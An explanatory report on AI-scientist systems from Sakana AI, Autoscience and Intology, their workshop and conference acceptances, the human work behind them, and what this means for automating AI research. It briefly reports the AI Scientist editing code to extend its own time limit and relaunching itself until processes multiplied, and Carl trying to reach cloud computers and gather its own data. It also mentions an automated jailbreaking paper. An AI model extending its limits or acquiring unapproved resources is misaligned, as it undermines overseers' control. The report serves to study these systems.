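# AI-scientist systems with accepted papers, and why they fall short of automating frontier AI research

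## What was claimed in 2024 and 2025, and the background to it

In March 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its software had written an entire machine-learning paper, and that the paper had passed peer review at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's three leading conferences. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes it as, to the company's knowledge, the first fully AI-generated paper to pass the same review that human scientists go through. Two start-ups, Autoscience and Intology, made rival claims that year. All three companies had built AI-scientist systems, which use one or more language models to propose a study, run its experiments and write the paper.

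The claims matter beyond academic publishing because the papers were about machine learning. Software that can do machine-learning research might eventually do the research that leads to better software of the same kind. The acceptance of such a paper therefore raises the questions of whether AI can automate frontier AI development, the work by which leading laboratories make their next, more capable models, and whether governments should treat the acceptance as a warning. The answers depend largely on what "accepted" means, which varies a good deal between venues in this field.

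### How a machine-learning paper gets accepted

Computer scientists publish their main results at conferences more than in journals. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* article on Sakana AI's system, describes the top conferences as the field's primary venues for archival publication, which puts papers in the permanent record.

Authors upload a manuscript without their names on it. The organisers send it to a few researchers in the same area, who also stay anonymous (hence "double-blind"), and each of these reviewers writes a report and gives scores. Under the guidelines of NeurIPS, another of the three leading conferences, reviewers give separate marks for soundness, presentation and contribution, then an overall mark and their confidence in it. At the workshop that Sakana AI used, an overall 6 meant "weak accept" and a 7 "accept". Someone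 senior (an area chair at a conference, usually the organisers at a workshop) then reads the reports and makes the final decision, the meta-review, guided but not bound by the scores. At a main conference, authors can also answer their reviewers and improve the paper before the decision. Sakana AI pointed out that its workshop did not have this exchange.

A workshop is a small meeting on one theme that accompanies a conference. Researchers propose and run the workshops, and ICLR chose from 122 proposals for 2025. Workshop papers usually report preliminary work, some of which later becomes a conference paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), Sakana AI's technical report, puts typical acceptance rates at 60 to 80 per cent for workshops and 20 to 30 per cent for the main tracks of the leading conferences. Lu and colleagues give a rate of 70 per cent for the workshop that reviewed Sakana AI's papers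 and 32 per cent for the ICLR main conference that year.

The "tiny paper", a format of about two pages, ranks below the ordinary workshop paper. ICLR ran a conference-wide track for tiny papers in 2023 and 2024, partly to give beginners an easier way in and partly to celebrate intermediate results. For 2025 it dropped that track and had each workshop host its own for tiny or short papers, with criteria that could differ between workshops. A 2025 tiny paper was therefore formally a workshop paper too, which is the source of some of the dispute over priority.

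### The demonstrations

Sakana AI introduced the first version of its system, The AI Scientist, in August 2024, according to The Decoder's article *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal*. That version needed people to write a code template, a small working experiment that the system then varied. The company advertised a cost of as little as $15 per paper, according to the German broadcaster DW. It scored the papers with an automated reviewer, a language model that used the NeurIPS guidelines, and submitted none of them for outside review.

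Autoscience's system, Carl, came next. On 3 March 2025 AI News (2025) reported that the Tiny Papers track at ICLR had accepted papers by Carl, and that the company had withdrawn them while conference organisers worked out rules for such work. Three of four submissions had been accepted, and Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* noted "varying levels of human input". In late April Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, reported that a full-length workshop paper had also been accepted. It tests whether a simple classifier, reading a language model's internal state at the first tokens of a text, can predict that the model will refuse a request, and reports 93.1 per cent accuracy.

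Sakana AI's second version, The AI Scientist-v2, worked without a human-written template. The company arranged its test in advance with ICLR's leadership and the organisers of "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop that collects negative results about deep learning, and obtained ethics approval from the University of British Columbia. The system produced three of the 43 papers under review. One reported that a training penalty meant to help neural networks recombine familiar parts in new ways failed to do so, and it received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Sakana AI then withdrew the paper, as all parties had agreed beforehand, and the organisers never wrote a meta-review.

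Intology's system, Zochi, had two papers at ICLR 2025 workshops, according to the forum discussion *AI-authored papers*. One proposed a way to adapt a language model to several tasks at once without the tasks interfering with each other, and its reviewers scored it 7, 6 and 7. The other, "Siege", described an automated method of jailbreaking a language model, or getting it to break its safety rules, over several turns of conversation. An expanded version, "Tempest", then appeared in the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ACL meeting is a leading conference on language technology, and it had accepted 21.3 per cent of submissions the year before. Intology reported a meta-review score of 4, which it said placed the paper in the top 8.2 per cent of submissions. People still made the figures, checked the results and wrote the replies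 to reviewers.

| Date | System and developer | Venue | Submitted and accepted | The developer's own claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Scientist, Sakana AI | None | None submitted | Sakana AI: showed for the first time that end-to-end automation of machine-learning research is possible |
| March and April 2025 | Carl, Autoscience | ICLR 2025 workshops | 3 of 4 accepted, later withdrawn; then 1 full-length workshop paper accepted | Autoscience, as quoted by Buntz: first AI system to produce academically peer-reviewed research |
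| March 2025 | The AI Scientist-v2, Sakana AI | ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results | 1 of 3 scored above the threshold; all withdrawn by prior agreement | Sakana AI: first fully AI-generated paper to pass the review that human scientists face |
| 2025 | Zochi, Intology | ICLR 2025 workshops, then the ACL 2025 main conference | 2 workshop papers accepted; 1 of 1 accepted at ACL | Intology: first AI system to pass peer review independently at a conference of the top rank |
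| March 2026 | The AI Scientist, both versions, Sakana AI and university partners | *Nature* | 1 article by the human researchers; no new AI-written paper | Lu and colleagues: a pipeline that automates the whole scientific process, end to end |

The *Nature* article in the last row was written by people about the system, and the review it describes is the workshop test of early 2025. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* appeared after the *Nature* article, about a year after the event in its headline. Anyone who counts announcements will therefore count the same paper, the one that scored 6, 7 and 6, at least twice.

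Later work has claimed less autonomy. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that helped with a paper on training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard training algorithm. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a main-conference talk. Its human authors had thoroughly verified and edited the manuscript, and they present the system as their tool. Yanan Sui, ICLR's senior workshop chair for 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written submissions, though he admitted that conferences usually cannot reliably detect them.

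### Who was first

Autoscience went public first, with its report on Carl on 3 March 2025. Sakana AI's workshop was due to send out its decisions two days later, according to the call for papers that Williams circulated, *ICLR 2025 workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better*. In a footnote, Sakana AI objected that Carl's papers were only partly AI-generated, because people had written the related-work section, polished the language and edited the citations. The Tiny Papers track also asked less of authors than most workshop tracks did. It aims to be inclusive, and it accepted Carl's papers even though the reviewers had on average recommended rejection.

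According to Buntz, Autoscience said that its success rate was higher than Sakana AI's (three in four against one in three) and that its papers had gone through meta-review. It also said that it had used standard ICLR workshops, while Sakana AI had picked a niche venue for negative results.

Most of these points hold up, and they count against both companies. Carl's tiny papers were accepted, but without favourable scores if Sakana AI's account of the reviews is right. Sakana AI's own paper scored well but never received a final decision. The company conceded in its announcement that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper, although Lu and colleagues later wrote that the organisers thought acceptance very likely. AI News reported that Autoscience's staff had helped with the related-work section and the language only for Carl's debut paper, while citations and formatting remained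 manual throughout. Each company described the venue for Carl's papers accurately but omitted the part that did not suit it. The papers were submitted to workshops, as tiny papers.

Intology avoided this argument by claiming a different first, acceptance at a main conference, which is much harder to get into than the other two venues. However, people rather than the system corresponded with the reviewers.

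Competing claims to be first continued into 2026. In March, Buntz (2026), in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, reported that Autoscience still called Carl the first, and in July the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) described Sakana AI's paper as the first. The researchers behind Sakana AI's paper have used both wordings. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the preprint of their *Nature* article, write of "the first instance" of a fully AI-generated paper getting through peer review, but in the journal the same sentence has "an example". The journal's wording is safer, because which system was first depends on the criterion. Carl has the earliest date, The AI Scientist-v2 the strongest claim to a text that no person touched, and Zochi the most selective venue.

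### Frontier AI development and government triggers

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines AI R&D as all the work of developing and improving AI systems, including safety research. Frontier AI development is one part of it. The paper divides AI R&D into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and gathering data), running the experiments, sometimes across many machines, and analysing the results. AI-scientist systems do each of these on a small scale, so their papers look like evidence about automating AI R&D as a whole.

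The leading laboratories want to automate AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in 2025 thought one was a few years away. If the laboratories succeed, AI systems could help create more capable AI systems, which could then produce further improvements. Many copies could work in parallel around the clock, as far as computing power allowed. Shortages of computing power might slow this process, and Chan and colleagues stress that evidence for the more dramatic scenarios is limited, but they think at least some acceleration is plausible.

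Faster progress from such a loop would bring the benefits of AI forward, but it could also bring forward dangerous capabilities, including some that bear on weapons of mass destruction, before defences against them exist. Institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. Oversight inside the laboratories might weaken at the same time, because fewer human researchers would be doing the work and those who remained might no longer know the code well enough to spot errors. Chan and colleagues also allow that oversight might improve, if AI proves good at checking AI. Governments have reason to want an early sign of the acceleration, because they may have little time left to act once it is obvious.

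A trigger is an observable sign of this kind that, by prior agreement, obliges a government to investigate or act. Finding a good one for AI research has proved difficult. Chan and colleagues propose a long list of measurements, including how researchers spend their time and how spending is divided between people and machines. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that nobody has said what value of such a measurement would indicate too much risk. Earlier proposals mostly used conditions based on technical properties of a finished model, such as its results on tests for dangerous capabilities or signs of misalignment. More recent proposals for pacing AI development add capability checkpoints and caps on the computing power that goes into capabilities research.

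An accepted paper is appealingly simple compared with these. Acceptance either happens or does not, it has a date, and people outside the company decide it. Under the proposed paper criterion, the trigger fires when a paper written by AI passes peer review. It would have fired in March 2025 if workshops counted and some human editing were allowed. If the criterion required formal acceptance by the organisers and text with no human writing or editing, it would not have fired for Carl's debut paper, Sakana AI's paper or Zochi's ACL paper.

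## How the AI Scientist turns a topic into a paper

Sakana AI has published the code, the prompts and most of the settings for both versions of The AI Scientist, making it by far the best documented of the three systems. Both versions use existing language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic instead of one trained by Sakana. Sakana's researchers wrote the scaffold, the program that calls these models and gives them tools, memory and a fixed order of steps. The scaffold divides research into tasks small enough for a model to finish in a few calls, and it determines what happens when a task fails.

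### The first version: starting from working code

People first write a template, which sets the topic and the data before the model does anything. Sakana AI and researchers from Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute described the first version of the system in a 2024 report. In that version, a template consists of a simple plotting script, an empty paper in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine-learning researchers use, and code that reproduces a small, well-known training run. The main tests used three templates. One trains small diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, to reproduce two-dimensional shapes such as a circle or a dinosaur. Another trains a small language model on Shakespeare and other text. The third is about "grokking", in which a network's accuracy on new examples jumps long after it has memorised its training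 examples.

To generate ideas, the scaffold gives the model the template's code and the ideas so far, starting with one or two that people supply. It tells the model to act as an ambitious PhD student and propose something feasible using only that code. The model returns a title and an experimental plan, and rates from 1 to 10 how interesting, feasible and novel it considers the idea. It then has up to three rounds to revise. The scaffold adds the idea to an archive, which it shows the model when it asks for the next one, so that later ideas vary or extend earlier ones. One run of this loop yields about 50 ideas.

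The scores the model gives its own ideas do little to separate good ones from bad ones. The supplement to Yamada and colleagues' preprint includes an example from the grokking template. The seed idea has scores of 6 for interest and 4 each for feasibility and novelty. Of the first eight ideas the model added, five have the same scores, 9, 8 and 8. The idea behind the paper that the researchers chose as their case study of the first version also has these scores.

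The system then checks whether each idea is novel. The model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a public database of academic papers, and receives the ten best matches with their abstracts. It can search again, for up to ten rounds, or label the idea novel or not novel, and the scaffold discards ideas that fail the check. This works only if the model finds the right search terms and recognises the same idea under another name. Yamada and colleagues concede that the system can write a whole paper on an idea without detecting that someone has already explored it.

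The scaffold then passes the surviving idea to Aider, an open-source coding assistant that uses a language model to edit existing programs. Aider plans up to five experiments and changes the template's code for the first. The scaffold runs the new code, and if it crashes or takes more than two hours, Aider receives the error message and tries again, up to four times. After each successful experiment, Aider reads the results, adds notes to a journal and revises the plan for the next one. After the last experiment, it edits the plotting script and writes down what each figure shows, for use in the paper.

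Each experiment builds directly on the one before, so a poor early choice affects everything after it. Sakana AI's researchers later described the resulting studies as often short-sighted. The automatic debugging responds only to crashes and timeouts, so it misses programs that run smoothly but measure the wrong thing. After a timeout, the model sometimes edited the code to extend its time limit instead of making the program faster. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched the system itself, and the number of processes grew out of control.

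Aider then writes the paper section by section from the notes and figures, leaving the related work until last. It has 20 rounds of searching on Semantic Scholar for that section, and the scaffold copies the details of each chosen reference into the file. A further pass removes repetition, and Aider gets up to five attempts to fix compilation errors. The resulting papers can still be thin. *AI Scientist in Practice* (2025), an outside reproduction, examined five manuscripts that cost about $9 each. Each had only four to seven citations, all to work published before 2019. The set also contained placeholder images, repeated sections and unfinished conclusions.

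Many ideas never became papers at all. The supplement gives the yield for four language models, each of which worked through 51 or 52 ideas per template:

| Language model | Papers completed (diffusion / language / grokking) | Mean score from Sakana AI's automated reviewer | Approximate cost per template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37 / 19 / 25 | 2.97 / 2.89 / 3.4 | $250 |
| GPT-4o | 16 / 15 / 12 | 2.81 / 2.60 / 2.67 | $300 |
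| DeepSeek Coder | 28 / 19 / 32 | 2.61 / 2.63 / 2.81 | $10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20 / 19 / 27 | 1.3 / 1.16 / 1.11 | $120 |

"Completed" here means only that the document compiled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, completed papers for 81 of 154 ideas. GPT-4o completed fewer, 43, largely because it struggled with LaTeX. The cost of a completed paper works out to roughly $7 to $13 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $19 to $25 with GPT-4o and well under a dollar with DeepSeek Coder, so the advertised $15 holds for only some models. The scores use the NeurIPS scale of 1 to 10, on which 4 is a borderline rejection, and the best paper got a 5.

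### The second version: ideas without a template

The first version needed a new template for each topic, and the main aim of the second, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), was to remove that requirement. People supply only a description of a topic, such as a workshop's call for papers. The model then writes something like a short grant proposal, with a hypothesis, related work, an abstract, a list of experiments and a list of risks. At each turn it either searches Semantic Scholar or finalises the idea. According to the prompt quoted in *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, a blogger's walk-through of the public code, the model "should" search at least once, although the blogger describes the search as compulsory.

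Without a template to limit them, proposals can include more work than the rest of the system carries out. The proposal for the workshop paper that scored 6, 7 and 6 listed two standard benchmarks that test how well models recombine familiar parts, a translation task, a task converting questions into formal queries, and comparisons with rival methods. The finished paper covers only synthetic arithmetic expressions. Data is one constraint on such plans, because the system loads public datasets from Hugging Face, an online repository, using examples in the prompt, and people have to download and describe any others. They did this for a study of crop pests, one of the other two papers that Sakana AI submitted. People also decided which ideas went forward to the experiments.

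### Four stages of experiments

The scaffold's experiment progress manager takes each idea through four stages. Within a stage, each attempt at writing and running an experiment is called a node.

| Stage | Task | When it ends | Nodes allowed for the submitted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Get a minimal version of the idea working | A prototype runs successfully | 21 |
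| 2. Hyperparameter tuning | Adjust settings such as the learning rate and the length of training | Training curves level off and the code works on at least two datasets | 12 |
| 3. Research agenda | Run the main experiments | The budget runs out | 12 |
| 4. Ablation studies | Remove or vary one component at a time to see what it contributes | The budget runs out | 12 |

According to the preprint's supplement, the system instead leaves stage 2 only if its code outperforms a baseline on measures the language model chose right after proposing the idea. Under either rule, nobody outside the system judges whether the experiment is ready. In stage 3, the manager also checks running times and suggests making the experiments more complex if they finish much faster than necessary.

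At the end of a stage, a language model compares the attempts and picks the most promising one. The next stage starts from that attempt's code, and the system abandons the other branches, so a bad pick in stage 1 or 2 can still determine the whole study. By then, though, the system has explored far more alternatives than the first version could.

### The tree search

Within a stage, the nodes form a tree. A new node goes through the following cycle:

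1. The model writes a short plan and a complete Python program that carries it out.
2. The scaffold runs the program, for an hour at most. If it crashes, the scaffold stores the error message, marks the node "buggy" and stops there.
3. If the program finishes, the model writes a second script that turns the saved results into charts.
4. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, examines the charts. If it finds a fault such as a missing legend or a misleading plot, the node also counts as buggy. Otherwise it is "non-buggy".

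The scaffold then selects several nodes to extend in parallel. With a preset probability it picks a buggy node, and the model tries to repair the code using the error message. Otherwise it picks a non-buggy node, and the model tries to improve the experiment. A language model chooses among the non-buggy nodes based on their results, how training progressed and the quality of the charts. This is a best-first search, which extends the most promising branch first. For the workshop papers, Sakana AI set the probability of repair to 1.0 and allowed up to three repairs in a row, so repairing broken code took priority over improving working code. The researchers lowered the probability to 0.2 in later experiments.

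Some nodes have special jobs. In stage 2, hyperparameter nodes test new settings, and in stage 4, ablation nodes test the effect of removing or altering a component. The scaffold records what both have tried so that the model does not repeat itself. Replication nodes rerun an experiment with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting values. There are three replication nodes by default, according to the blogger's walk-through. An aggregation node then combines their results into averages and standard deviations without running new experiments.

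The replications are the system's main statistical safeguard, and the other prompts rely on them. When the model looks for the biggest problem in an experiment, its instructions include "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", on the grounds that a later step will deal with it. Replication exposes results that depended on a lucky start, but it cannot expose a mistake in the program, because every copy runs the same code.

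The stage budgets for the submitted papers add up to 57 nodes. The public code runs up to four at once, so if each node took its full hour, the search would last a little over 14 hours. That fits the overall times the researchers report, which range from several hours to a limit of 15 in the technical report and from several hours to "over 15 h" in the journal.

### A search tree from an actual run

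Yamada and colleagues include an annotated tree from a study of shortcuts in their *Nature* paper. A neural network takes a shortcut when it learns an easy clue instead of the feature that matters. For example, it may recognise a seven by its colour because most sevens in the training data are red. Networks tend to learn such clues early, so the model's idea was to suppress whatever the network learns fastest to try to make it rely on better features.

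The root node built a simple test by taking MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and adding colours that partly gave away the answer. The program then slowed down learning in particular weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and measured whether the network became less dependent on colour. Another node tuned how much the program slowed learning and improved the charts.

The other annotations record both repairs and extensions. One node fixed a crash during training, strengthened the colour clue and added CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Another balanced the combinations of colour and digit because some groups were empty. The study then moved on to Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background tends to indicate the type of bird. Another node replaced uneven data splits with a sample that represented every group, and switched to a ResNet, a common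 type of image network, already trained on other pictures. One more node fixed a bug in how the code stored results. The stage 4 ablations varied the length of the warm-up period, the strength of the penalty and how it adapts during training.

Four of these nodes repaired code or data, work that also takes up much of a human researcher's week. The data repairs are more impressive because an empty group does not necessarily crash a program and can go unnoticed. Moving from coloured digits to CelebA and Waterbirds is conventional, however, because researchers commonly use all three to study shortcuts. The annotations record what the system tried at each node but not whether the suppression worked, so the tree is evidence that the search can keep a study going through several datasets and failures, but not that it discovered anything. This study did not lead to any of the three workshop submissions.

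### The model that checks the figures

The vision-language model has a lot of influence because its comments help determine which nodes stay in the study's record. The supplement to the preprint documents a run from August 2025 in enough detail to check those comments against the numbers. The idea, again about shortcuts, was to penalise a network whenever its predictions changed with an attribute that should not matter, such as colour. The system compared several variants of this penalty with ordinary training.

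The experiment that the system selected at the end of stage 3 used three datasets. On two of them every method scored 100 per cent, including ordinary training, so those tests could not show any benefit from the variants. On the third, a collection of small photographs called CIFAR-10, the system measured accuracy on the group of images that each network classified least accurately. Ordinary training reached 80.9 per cent, the best variant 81.5 per cent and a "multi-scale" variant 71.1 per cent, the lowest of the four. Yet the vision model's comment on the chart of these results describes the multi-scale variant as "performing slightly better than other methods", and the summary of the model's feedback lists improved robustness as a benefit of that variant. Another of the model's comments on the same experiment correctly describes little or no improvement from any variant.

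Stage 4 did not clear this up. The researchers reproduce one of its ten ablations, in which overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44 per cent, compared with 87 to 92 per cent in stage 3. The conditions had evidently changed, so the ablation can hardly explain the earlier result. The vision model is useful for catching unlabelled axes and missing legends, but this run gives little reason to trust its interpretation of a chart.

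### Writing and reflection

Before the writing begins, a language model condenses the journal of experiments into summaries. Another call produces a script that plots the final figures from the saved data files. The blogger's walk-through describes this as a defence against invented results, because the model has to load the data and never receives the raw numbers. The defence is incomplete because the same prompt lets the model copy individual numbers from the summaries.

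A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 then writes the whole paper at once, whereas the first version of the system wrote it section by section. Sakana AI's researchers wrote a prompt for the workshop, explaining that the organisers wanted negative or inconclusive results. The prompt set a four-page limit and gave advice on each section, including to make the title "catchy and informative". The system also searches the literature for citations, in up to 20 rounds.

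The model then revises its draft in a reflection loop, where it receives the draft with a list of possible problems and returns a corrected version. The scaffold adds the output of a LaTeX checker, the current length of the paper, the names of unused figures and any references to figures that do not exist. The vision model gets a picture of each figure from the finished PDF, with the caption and the sentences that mention it, and reports whether they match. Two of the nine points on the list of problems concern rigour and invented details, and the rest concern layout, figures, length and completeness. None requires the model to compare the text with the experiment code.

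Some drafts still had broken citations, missing or duplicated figures, or the wrong length, and people filtered those drafts out before submission. More seriously, the writing model works mostly from summaries that other models wrote, so if a summary misdescribes an experiment, the paper is likely to repeat the mistake.

### Which models wrote the submitted papers

The description in *Nature* does not quite match the system that produced the workshop papers. It lists o3 for generating ideas and critiquing code, and Claude Sonnet 4 for writing code, but both models came out after the workshop had finished its reviews in March 2025. According to the appendix to the 2025 technical report, the second release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code, and GPT-4o gave feedback on results and figures and wrote the summaries. The workshop result therefore reflects models from 2024, and the scores for newer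 models come from separate experiments.

### Scores with newer models and more nodes

In one of these experiments, Yamada and colleagues ran the system with language models ranging from GPT-4 (2023) to Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). Newer models tended to produce higher-scoring papers. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517), and the trend is very unlikely to be due to chance. With the newest models, the average paper scored close to what the researchers consider borderline for a workshop.

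The other experiment varied the size of the search. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 and allowed a total of 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes for stages 3 and 4. To keep the comparison fair, they saved the state of the search after stage 3, considered only its first 2, 4, 8 or 16 nodes, and reran stage 4 from the best of them with the same number of new nodes. Scores rose with the number of nodes, but only from about 3.2 to about 4.0 out of 10.

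All of these scores came from Sakana AI's own automated reviewer, and no person reviewed the papers for these charts. On some measures, the reviewer agrees with conference decisions about as well as a second human committee would. Each point on the chart of search budgets is labeled "n = 30", but that counts five reviews each of six papers, which came from only three ideas. Reviewing the same paper five times with one model measures the model's consistency more than the quality of the system's work.

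The researchers conclude that future versions will be substantially more capable. The trend across language models supports some improvement, since it spans two years and several companies. The evidence on search budgets is weaker. More attempts produce papers that a language model rates somewhat higher, but language models also select the best attempts during the search, so the gain could come partly from better presentation.

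### How well Carl and Zochi are documented

No comparable account exists for the other two systems. Autoscience introduced Carl in a company blog post and Intology described Zochi in a technical report, but neither company has released its system openly, so outsiders cannot tell how many attempts failed before a paper succeeded or how often people stepped in. Yamada and colleagues report that people steered Zochi's experiments, in addition to helping with text and figures. They compete with Intology and have an interest in showing that their own system is more autonomous, but Intology itself presented Zochi's work as a collaboration between people and AI.

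## What the humans chose, checked and wrote

Nearly all the evidence about what people did for these papers comes from the companies, each of which had a reason to understate the human contribution. Their accounts are still specific enough to compare. Sakana AI's researchers made many choices but wrote none of the text, while staff at Autoscience and Intology also worked on the manuscripts.

### Sakana AI: selection without editing

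In its March 2025 announcement, Sakana AI wrote that its researchers "merely" gave the system a broad topic and picked three papers to submit. In later accounts, the same team described many more human decisions.

Sakana AI chose the venue, a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". Most workshops concentrate on a single topic, and the company says it preferred this one for its broader scope. The workshop's interest in negative results also suited a system whose ideas often fail. Sakana AI anticipated this criticism and replied that science needs places to publish negative findings, which is true but does not make the venue any less favourable. The company and the organisers agreed on three submissions to avoid overburdening the reviewers.

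To get ideas, the researchers gave the system the theme from the workshop's website. This produced about twenty ideas, all on core machine-learning topics, according to the April 2025 technical report by Yamada and colleagues. They then changed the prompt to ask for uses of deep learning in finance, psychology, agriculture, environmental science and public health, and got about twenty more. They chose two ideas from the first batch and one from the second, based on fit with the workshop and potential interest. For each idea, they ran the system several times with different random seeds and submitted the manuscript they considered best.

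The supplement to the 2026 preprint by Yamada and colleagues has exact counts, and they are higher:

| Subject of the paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Drafts | Submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalty (scores 6, 7 and 6) | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 | 1 | Above the threshold |
| Effect of wrong labels in training data on a network's confidence | The same 25 | 6 | 7 | 1 | Below |
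| Crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 | 1 | Below |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | 3 | 1 of 3 above |

The total of 161 ideas is about four times the number in the technical report, and nearly all of the difference is in the applied batch. For that batch, the researchers picked several datasets from Kaggle, a data-sharing site, including one of crop pests and one of chest X-rays. From the 136 ideas, they then chose one that matched the pest data. The researchers therefore shaped that study more than the other two, although they wrote none of it.

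The researchers filtered the system's output in three steps. They first checked that an idea suited the call for papers and that current language models could realistically carry it out. They then dropped experiments if the code crashed, the design did not match the hypothesis, or the tree search found nothing that worked in its first two stages. Finally, they rejected drafts with faults in their citations, figures or length. According to the author contributions in Yamada and colleagues' *Nature* article, Yutaro Yamada, Robert Lange and Shengran Hu read many of the generated papers to select submissions and checked the code.

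Much of the last step is clerical, and a program could probably do it. Deciding whether an experiment tests its hypothesis is harder, and is a large part of a supervisor's work. Here AI researchers did it before any reviewer saw the papers, although defects such as an overlap between training and test data still got through. The technical report describes a broader judgement than the *Nature* article does. In the report, the researchers chose the final manuscripts for their "overall coherence and scientific quality". The criteria in *Nature* are fit with the workshop, code that runs and correctly implements the idea, and correct formatting.

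The accounts also differ on when people intervened. According to the technical report, they chose among finished manuscripts, one per seed, after the system had completed each run alone. The later counts do not fit this, because the numbers of drafts and experimental attempts differ. The paper on the training penalty had three times as many drafts as attempts. The pest study had 16 attempts and only six drafts, so the system never wrote up at least ten of them. People probably also chose among the experimental results before the system wrote the drafts, which would agree with the statement in *Nature* that they filtered outputs "at each stage".

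Sakana AI's central claim survives all this. Every account agrees that nobody edited the code, results, figures or text of the submitted papers.

### Autoscience: approving steps and finishing manuscripts

Autoscience's staff gave Carl "continue" or "stop" signals at certain stages to avoid wasting computing power, according to AI News. The company said this did not influence the specifics of the research. That may be true of any one project, but staff also used the signals to choose which projects reached the end, so the effect was much like that of Sakana AI's filter.

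Staff also copied and pasted outputs between programs, because Carl sometimes relied on newer models that other software could not yet call directly. This help required little judgement, and Autoscience expected to automate it. Work on the manuscripts, such as correcting citations and helping with the debut paper's related-work section, required more judgement.

Before submitting, the team reviewed every line of Carl's code, reran the experiments and checked whether the ideas were new. Researchers from universities including MIT and Stanford also verified the work at a hackathon. These checks go further than those Sakana AI reported and make Carl's results more trustworthy. But because the reviewers received work that people had already vetted, the acceptances are weak evidence about what Carl produces when nobody checks it.

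Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that Carl often tried to connect to cloud computers or collect its own data, and that the company had blocked this for these experiments. He also thought that language models struggled with long-term planning and that people were better at it. The company said that the later full-length paper needed only small edits to citations and formatting. That paper developed an idea from the earlier submissions, but it is unclear whether Carl or the company's staff decided that the idea deserved a longer study.

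Cowan also said Autoscience sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read. Its success rate of three in four therefore applies only to the papers it chose to submit, out of an unknown total.

### Intology: checking, drawing and replying

The ACL paper, which is about testing chatbot safeguards, came from a newer version of Zochi than the workshop papers did. Intology says this version worked without people except when the manuscript was being prepared. Staff supplied only a general research domain, and Zochi chose the direction, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People made the figures, formatted the citations and corrected small errors in the writing. Yamada and colleagues may have meant the older version when they stated that humans steered Zochi's experiments, in which case the two companies do not contradict each other.

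Intology's staff reviewed Zochi's paper several times and verified all the code and results before submission. They also wrote the reply to the reviewers, so the paper's acceptance is not evidence that Zochi could have answered the reviewers itself.

Intology submitted only this paper, explaining that it considered the contribution valuable enough to publish and did not want to overwhelm the review process. The company says Zochi can usually validate a method in hours and complete a paper in days, so it could have had many other candidates. Its record of one acceptance from one submission therefore partly reflects its selection of the paper. Workshop reviewers had already accepted a preliminary version, which helped Intology make that selection.

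Intology says Zochi passed peer review "independently". *The Agentic Scientist* credits its human researchers, who did similar work on their manuscript, and calls their system a tool. Intology's staff are likewise the ACL paper's authors and take responsibility for validating its methods and interpreting its results. The two claims differ partly because of word choice, though the systems may also differ in how much they did alone.

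### The three divisions of labour compared

TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025) reported that Sakana AI had arranged its test with ICLR and obtained the reviewers' consent. An ICLR spokesperson confirmed that Autoscience and Intology had done neither for their workshop papers.

| Task | The AI Scientist-v2 | Carl | Zochi (ACL paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
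| Topic | People gave the workshop's theme, then a list of applied fields | Carl looked for directions in the literature; no human brief reported | People gave a research domain |
| Idea selection | People chose 3 of 161 | Carl proposed ideas; people checked that they were new | Zochi |
| Go or stop decisions | People filtered ideas, experiments and drafts | People gave signals at certain stages | None reported before the choice to submit |
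| Code checks | People checked that the code ran and matched the idea | People reviewed every line and reran experiments | People verified all code and results |
| Figures | System | Carl | People |
| Citations | System | Carl, with corrections and formatting by people | Zochi, with formatting by people |
| Text | System | Carl, with human help on the debut paper | Zochi, with minor human corrections |
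| Choice of venue | People, by agreement with the organisers | People | People |
| Reply to reviewers | No such exchange at the workshop | None reported | People |

The three companies' systems differed mostly in how much of the manuscript they produced alone, and Sakana AI's did the most. All three companies relied on people to check the code and decide whether to submit.

### What selection does to the evidence

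Choosing the best of several attempts can make an unreliable system look reliable. Suppose that a share *q* of runs produces a good enough paper and that the runs are independent. A single run fails with probability 1 − *q*, and all *n* runs fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of at least one good paper is then

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a person can spot the good paper, this is also the chance of having one worth submitting. With *q* = 0.1 and *n* = 10, that chance is 65 per cent, even though nine runs in ten fail on average. The values of *q* below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real one. The last column uses the number of drafts behind Sakana AI's successful paper.

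| Share of good runs (*q*) | 1 run | 10 runs | 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
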